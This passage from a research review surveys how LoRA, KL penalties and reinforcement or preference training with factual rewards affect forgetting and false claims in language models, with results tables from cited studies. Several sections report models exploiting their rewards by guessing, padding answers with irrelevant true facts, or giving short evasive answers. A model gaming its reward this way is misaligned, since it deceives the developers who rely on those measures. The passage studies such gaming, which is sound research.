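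The most serious objection is that the divergence is measured on the wrong prompts. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained models that handle images and text on five tasks in a row, including navigation, geometry and medical questions. They prove that the loss on an old task can't exceed

B √( H × D / 2 ),

where B is the range of the reward, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and D is the average divergence per token on the *old* task. The usual KL penalty limits divergence only on the new task.

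Even a divergence limit on the right prompts would have to be very tight to guarantee much. If B is 1 and answers have up to 200 tokens, a divergence of 0.0001 per token allows a loss of up to 10 percentage points. A divergence of 0.01 per token allows a loss of up to 100 points, so a limit set there guarantees nothing. The LoRA policies with the highest win rates in the AlpacaFarm test had diverged by several times more than 0.01 per token.

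In the experiments, models trained with GRPO forgot a lot with or without the KL penalty. The penalty raised the four-billion-parameter model's average accuracy at the end of training from 48.5% to 52.2%, but it did not consistently help across model sizes, and it always made the models learn each new task less well.

Luo and colleagues also used POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in an image. The original model scored 87.2. SFT lowered the score to 84.6, GRPO to 83.7 and GSPO, a variant of GRPO, to 80.8. Both reinforcement learning methods did worse than SFT on POPE, even though they preserved more of the model's abilities on average across all the benchmarks. A method that better preserves general ability may therefore not be better at preventing false claims, although describing an image is a different task from recalling a fact.

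### Limits on weights and limits on outputs

In the small network from *RL's Razor*, changes in the outputs predicted forgetting much better than changes in the weights.

| Measure of change | Variation in forgetting explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, averaged over the original model's outputs | 96% |
| KL divergence, averaged over the new model's outputs (as in RLHF) | 93% |
| Total difference in output probabilities | 80% |
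| Weight change, counting important weights more | 58% |
| Weight change, largest singular value | 58% |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 34% |

Shenfeld and colleagues could not test rank as a predictor of forgetting, because every method they used produced full-rank changes. The table therefore doesn't show whether LoRA's low rank reduces forgetting, but it does suggest that keeping the weights close to their old values is an inefficient way to preserve a model's behaviour.

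One advantage of limiting weights rather than outputs is that the limit applies whatever the user asks. To protect facts with a limit on outputs, developers could include factual questions that the original model answers correctly and penalise changes in those answers. This resembles self-distillation, which preserved facts far better than LoRA in the experiment by Kaplan and colleagues. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) proposes self-distillation for models that keep learning new tasks.

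Limiting changes to weights can also work well if it protects the right ones. Luo and colleagues penalised further changes to the weights that had moved most during earlier tasks. After five tasks, the model's average accuracy was 67.3%, compared with 55.9% for the best of the other reinforcement learning methods. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave only 56.2%. The targeted penalty barely reduced how well the model learned new tasks, and its POPE score was 87.1, almost the same as before training.

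## What happens when the reward checks answers or facts?

LoRA, KL penalties and weight averaging limit how much training can change a model. The alternative is to change what training rewards. Rewarding true claims sharply reduces false ones, and in one experiment answers also became slightly more detailed. Rewarding only a correct final answer can increase false claims, because it encourages guessing. Models can also exploit factual rewards by writing short, vague or irrelevant answers.

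### Rewards for a correct final answer

Many reasoning models learn from mathematics and programming problems with known answers. In the simplest version of this training, a program gives one point for the right final answer and none for anything else. Guessing therefore always has a higher expected score than answering "I don't know", as it does on the right-or-wrong benchmarks that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* criticises.

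Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the effect on refusals. They used PPO to train four models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They prompted the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer, but gave no reward for that reply.

After training, every model refused fewer unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on a set of unanswerable word problems, for example, fell from 30% to 8%. Three of the four trained models refused at most 9% of questions on each of the three test sets. One set contained factual questions, such as where all aliens are located.

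As a remedy, Song and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave the model one point for answering "I don't know" to them. OpenAI's o3-mini made these from training problems, for instance by deleting a number the solution needs. The table compares PPO without and with the unanswerable problems.

| | Refusals, unanswerable factual questions | Refusals, unanswerable mathematics | Accuracy, answerable mathematics (MATH-500) |
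|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% | 70% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% | 72% → 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% | 43% → 40% |

The fourth model, with 1.5 billion parameters, barely changed until the share of unanswerable problems reached 30%. The remedy also lowered accuracy by 3 to 10 points on a harder set of 40 competition problems.

The results on factual questions are striking because all the unanswerable training problems were mathematical. But the factual test contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that refused every factual question would score 100%. The reward also gives a point for "I don't know" only when a question has no answer, not when the model doesn't know the answer. A model that can tell these cases apart would still be expected to guess at facts it doesn't know, such as an obscure actor's birthplace.

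### Do reasoning models state more falsehoods?

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared six reasoning models with similar models without reasoning training. They used TruthfulQA, a Chinese counterpart called HalluQA, and HaluEval, in which a model chooses the correct answer from two options. The table shows three of their pairs, plus two OpenAI models they tested separately. Higher scores are better.

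| Without → with reasoning training | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0 → 45.2 | 70.6 → 51.8 | 59.1 → 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.7 → 6.9 | 38.4 → 11.6 | 32.0 → 3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.4 → 8.8 | 36.7 → 14.6 | 12.2 → 4.6 |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 59.0 → 62.4 | 62.6 → 70.2 | 53.1 → 56.0 |

The largest drops are weak evidence about the effects of reinforcement learning. Four of the six reasoning models, including both "Distill" models in the table, were trained by SFT on text from DeepSeek-R1. Their HaluEval scores are also implausibly low. Random guessing would score 50%, so a score of 11.6% probably means that many replies didn't contain an answer in the required form.

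DeepSeek-R1 did have large-scale reinforcement learning, and there is better evidence that it is less factual than DeepSeek-V3. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) had both models write long answers to questions from six benchmarks and checked the claims with VeriScore. DeepSeek-R1's average precision was 44.7%, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, and it also made fewer true claims per answer (27.0, compared with 30.7). QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, also had lower precision than Qwen2.5-32B (38.3%, compared with 51.4%), but it made more true claims.

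By contrast, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 beat GPT-4o on all three of Li and Ng's tests, and the reasoning version of GPT-5 made errors about half as often as the main version when both could browse the web. Zhang and colleagues found that GRPO with a reward for correct answers improved factual recall when the training questions were factual. Reinforcement learning for reasoning therefore doesn't always make a model less factual. Comparisons between finished models can't isolate its effect, because the developers may have changed other parts of the training too.

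### Why an answer-only reward might cause errors

Li and Ng offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p, and let G be the gradient that makes the correct answer more likely. A single sampled answer gives a gradient of G if it is right and zero if it is wrong. The mean is pG and the variance is p(1 − p)‖G‖², so the standard deviation divided by the size of the mean is

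√( (1 − p) / p ).

This ratio is 1 when p is 50% and about 10 when p is 1%. On hard questions, the model therefore learns nothing from most samples and changes a lot after an occasional one. Li and Ng argue that the model must vary its answers to find the rare correct ones, which raises the risk of false statements. A model that always gives the same wrong answer never receives a gradient that would correct it.

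These arguments explain why training might fail to remove errors, but not why a model would make more errors than before. A simpler explanation for new guesses is that the reward gives no credit for abstaining. The reward also doesn't penalize false statements in reasoning that reaches a correct answer. Li and Ng looked at 200 HaluEval questions that DeepSeek-V3 got right and DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, and traced most of the errors to mistakes in the intermediate reasoning.

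Their remedy, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), checks each sentence of the reasoning against Wikipedia passages. A sentence scores +1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. The total reward for an answer with N sentences is

R = R_answer + (1/N) × (sum of the sentence scores),

where R_answer is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. FSPO uses GRPO but adjusts the advantage sentence by sentence. If a good answer contains a sentence that the passages contradict, training makes that sentence less likely, even as it makes the rest more likely. In a poor answer, it makes the supported sentences more likely.

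Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B with FSPO on 2,000 factual questions and about 8,000 mathematics problems. Its score rose from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA and from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval, while its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 65.2% to 89.5%. Some of this gain may come from learning the answer format, since training started from a pretrained model that scored close to chance on HaluEval. Ordinary GRPO on the same data is a more informative comparison, and FSPO had higher HaluEval accuracy and more factual reasoning than GRPO throughout training. Their responses were about the same length, so shorter answers don't explain FSPO's advantage.

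### Preference pairs ranked by accuracy

Factual rewards for longer text began with DPO. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models to write biographies and answer medical questions. For each of 296 people, they sampled ten biographies, scored them automatically for factuality and marked the higher-scoring one in each pair as preferred. This produced up to 45 pairs per person, or 13,320 in total, without human labels.

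They tried two scores, FActScore and one that used no outside source. For the second, GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and Llama answered it 20 times. The share of samples that gave the most common answer served as the model's confidence in the claim, and the biography's score was the average confidence over all its claims.

| Llama-2-7B | Biographies: true and false claims | Biographies: share true | Medical: true and false claims | Medical: share true |
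|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat | 19.0 and 6.4 | 74.8% | 9.6 and 5.5 | 63.6% |
| SFT | 12.2 and 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 and 6.8 | 63.5% |
| SFT, then DPO on FActScore | 17.1 and 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 and 3.5 | 78.3% |
| SFT, then DPO on confidence | 11.3 and 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4 and 4.8 | 70.4% |

Tian and colleagues emphasise the comparison with Llama-2-Chat, Meta's RLHF-trained assistant. Training on FActScore rankings cut the share of false claims by 58% in biographies, from 25.2% to 10.5%, and by 40% in medical answers. But Llama-2-Chat is a general assistant and the other models were trained on these exact tasks, so the SFT model is a fairer baseline. The reductions from the SFT model are just as large, at 65% and 41%.

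FActScore both ranked the training pairs and graded the results, so the model could have learned to exploit FActScore's mistakes. To check this, Tian and colleagues hired people to count the errors in biographies from Llama-1. By the human count, accuracy rose from 58% to 85%. FActScore gave higher figures, 67% and 92%, but almost the same gain.

The confidence ranking supplied no facts about the people, yet it cut false claims in biographies by more than half and true claims by only 7%. Much of the improvement must have come from leaving out claims in which the model had low confidence, which supports the view that many errors in biographies are guesses. This method can't remove a misconception in which the model has high confidence.

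Tian and colleagues didn't test whether people found the new answers more useful. The writing became terser and less conversational. One biography of Greta Gerwig names the films *Frances Ha* and *Mistress America* twice, once for her acting and once for her directing.

### Correcting labels that favour false answers

Chaduvula and colleagues call their method of swapping labels that favour false answers factuality-aware DPO (F-DPO). It also adds a margin to the DPO loss:

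−log σ( β(m − λΔh) ).

Here m measures how much training has raised the log probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Δh is 1 if only the preferred answer is true and 0 if both are true or both are false. In the main experiments, λ was 100.

The margin keeps the model learning from a pair for much longer. The strength of each update is proportional to σ(−β(m − λΔh)). For example, if β = 0.1 and m has reached 50, the strength is still 99.3% of its maximum with the margin, but only 0.7% without it, so the model without the margin has almost stopped learning from that pair.

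In Qwen3-8B, the model with the largest drop, the hallucination rate was 42.4% before training and 30.2% after standard DPO. Swapping the labels alone brought it to 28.0%, the margin alone to 15.0%, and both together to 8.4%, so the margin accounted for most of the improvement over standard DPO. But F-DPO didn't help every model. Gemma-2-2B's hallucination rate rose from 9.8% before training to 11.6% after F-DPO.

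The main weakness is that GPT-4o-mini served as both labeller and judge, and its factuality scores sometimes reflected qualities other than factuality. One prompt was a request for a secretive way to divorce without involving lawyers or the authorities. GPT-4o-mini gave standard DPO's reply a factuality score of 1 out of 10 because the reply promoted illegal and unethical behaviour. F-DPO's more cautious replies to such requests scored much higher, so part of the measured gain may be better handling of harmful requests. Chaduvula and colleagues report a correlation of 0.8 between the judge and human annotators on a sample, which is good but does not rule out this kind of bias.

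The fivefold improvement for Qwen3-8B also didn't carry over to ordinary instructions. On AlpacaEval, its hallucination rate rose from only 1.7% before training to 3.0% after F-DPO, a small increase of roughly ten responses out of 805. The results on multiple-choice TruthfulQA, which needs no judge, are more encouraging. F-DPO raised Qwen2.5-14B's MC1 score from 50.0% to 58.5%, while standard DPO lowered it to 47.2%.

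### Checking facts during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, unlike in DPO, the policy keeps generating new answers, so it can find weaknesses in the reward that nobody anticipated. Chen and colleagues tested this in a study they revised in July 2026. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before writing long factual answers. The original VeriScore takes about two minutes to check a response, too slow for this training, so they built a version that takes less than five seconds.

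Their reward for a response with T claims, F of them supported, is

R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the response to the original model's, otherwise 0).

The first term is roughly precision, the second rewards detail, and the third is meant to keep answers relevant and helpful. A response in the wrong format gets −1.

With a higher weight λ, the model can add more doubtful claims and still raise its expected reward. Suppose a response has 40 claims, 29 of them supported. With λ = 0, adding another claim raises the expected reward only if the claim is at least 71% likely to be supported. With λ = 0.1, the threshold falls to 62%.

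Chen and colleagues first used SFT to train the model on the most accurate of ten answers it had written to each question. This raised average precision from 45.0% to 55.9% but cut the number of supported claims by a quarter. They then ran GRPO with different versions of the reward. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

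| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail, λ = 0.01 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

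The second version has the highest precision and makes far more supported claims than the original model. But GPT-4o preferred its answers only 37% of the time, because the model had learned to add true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes wrote that he was an immigration attorney and that few details were available, then listed facts about immigration law.

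Adding the preference term largely solved this problem. For their main version, Chen and colleagues used a reward with the precision and preference terms but not the detail term. This version halved the number of unsupported claims and increased the number of supported ones by 23%. DPO on pairs ranked by precision reached nearly the same precision, 67.8%, but its answers won only 37.8% of comparisons. The difference may come from the reward as much as from the algorithm, since the ranking of the DPO pairs ignored relevance.

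This is the strongest result for a factual reward on long answers, although no human checked the claims. Training and evaluation used different models to check claims and different judges of helpfulness, which makes overfitting to one judge less likely. But both relied on the VeriScore method, so a flaw in that method could affect both. Win rates also varied across question sets. On FACTORY, a set of especially hard questions, GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers 47% of the time.

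### Credit for "I don't know"

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, gave models a small reward for abstaining. For short questions, a correct answer scored 1, an abstention 0.1, a wrong answer 0 and a reply in the wrong format −0.2. Guessing therefore had a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of being right was above 10%. They trained Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B using GRPO without a KL penalty, on a mixture of trivia, mathematics and questions requiring long answers.

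On the TriviaQA benchmark, Qwen3-4B's wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 28.9% while its correct answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4%, so the model was not just refusing more. On SimpleQA, a much harder benchmark, wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0% entirely because the model declined to answer more often. Its correct answers also fell, from 2.7% to 1.8%.

The MiMo model became more cautious before it became much more accurate. Its rate of wrong answers on TriviaQA fell steeply in the first 40 training steps, but its accuracy rose little until after that. The caution also depended on the prompt. In a separate experiment, half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When Wang and colleagues left that instruction out of the test prompts, the model refused none of the unanswerable questions.

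### Short and evasive answers

For long answers, Wang and colleagues used a stricter rule. A judge model compared every claim with reference documents, and the response earned 1 point only if the documents supported all of its claims. For some questions, the policy received the reference text too. For open-ended questions adapted from TriviaQA, only the judge saw the documents. The full reward was

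R = (1 if every claim is supported, otherwise 0) − 0.2 × (format penalty) − 0.2 × (penalty for too little information).

Each penalty ranged from 0 to 1. An all-or-nothing score strongly favours short answers. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being supported, an answer with 5 claims earns the point 77% of the time, and one with 20 claims only 36% of the time. The longer answer therefore scores 0.41 points lower on average than the shorter one, while it can gain at most 0.2 by avoiding the information penalty.

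The models' answers did get shorter. The table shows averages for Qwen3-4B on 100 questions from each benchmark. The number of true claims is the average number of claims multiplied by the share that were true, and the remaining claims are counted as false.

| | Share true | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, before | 28.7% | 4.8 | 11.8 |
| FActScore, after | 75.7% | 6.1 | 1.9 |
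| LongFact, before | 89.9% | 20.3 | 2.3 |
| LongFact, after | 97.3% | 14.3 | 0.4 |

On the FActScore questions, training removed most of the false claims and slightly increased the true ones, even though the model refused about 30% of the questions. On LongFact, where the model was already accurate, training removed six true claims per answer along with two false ones, which many readers would consider a bad trade. These tests were judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, a different model from the judge used in training, so the gains in accuracy don't depend on the training judge.

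Wang and colleagues tried two other ways of keeping answers informative. One gave a point if a judge rated the response more informative than the original model's. This did not increase the number of claims, perhaps because the judge tended to pick the shorter, more accurate answers. The other rewarded the number of claims relative to the original model's answer, which produced longer answers but the lowest accuracy of the methods they compared. Replacing the all-or-nothing score with the share of claims supported made little difference.

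Answers can also get shorter when the reward doesn't check facts. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained models at Meta to decide whether posts broke a policy and to explain the decision. When they rewarded only the decision, explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Measured factual errors also fell, but only because the explanations contained fewer statements to check. Liu and colleagues responded by also rewarding the explanation's length and the quality of its reasoning.

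Designers are converging on rewards with several parts. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, combines a factual reward with a general preference reward, a format reward and a penalty for excessive length. Judges can still favour a confident falsehood, so the preference reward brings back some of the incentive that may have caused the original problem. It's safer with a small weight, as in Chen and colleagues' reward, where winning the comparison was worth only 0.1 points.

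### Factual rewards with LoRA

None of these studies compares LoRA with full fine-tuning, so they can't show which works better with a factual reward. Neither Tian and colleagues nor Li and Ng mention LoRA. Chaduvula and colleagues used QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores each frozen weight in four bits.

Their experiment therefore uses adapters throughout while changing the labels and the loss. Standard DPO raised the hallucination rate in most of the models even with low-rank adapters. F-DPO brought the rate below its starting value in all but one of those models. Kang and colleagues also used LoRA when they made biographies more accurate with PPO and a conservative reward model. Training with low-rank adapters can evidently make a model more or less factual, depending on what the training rewards.
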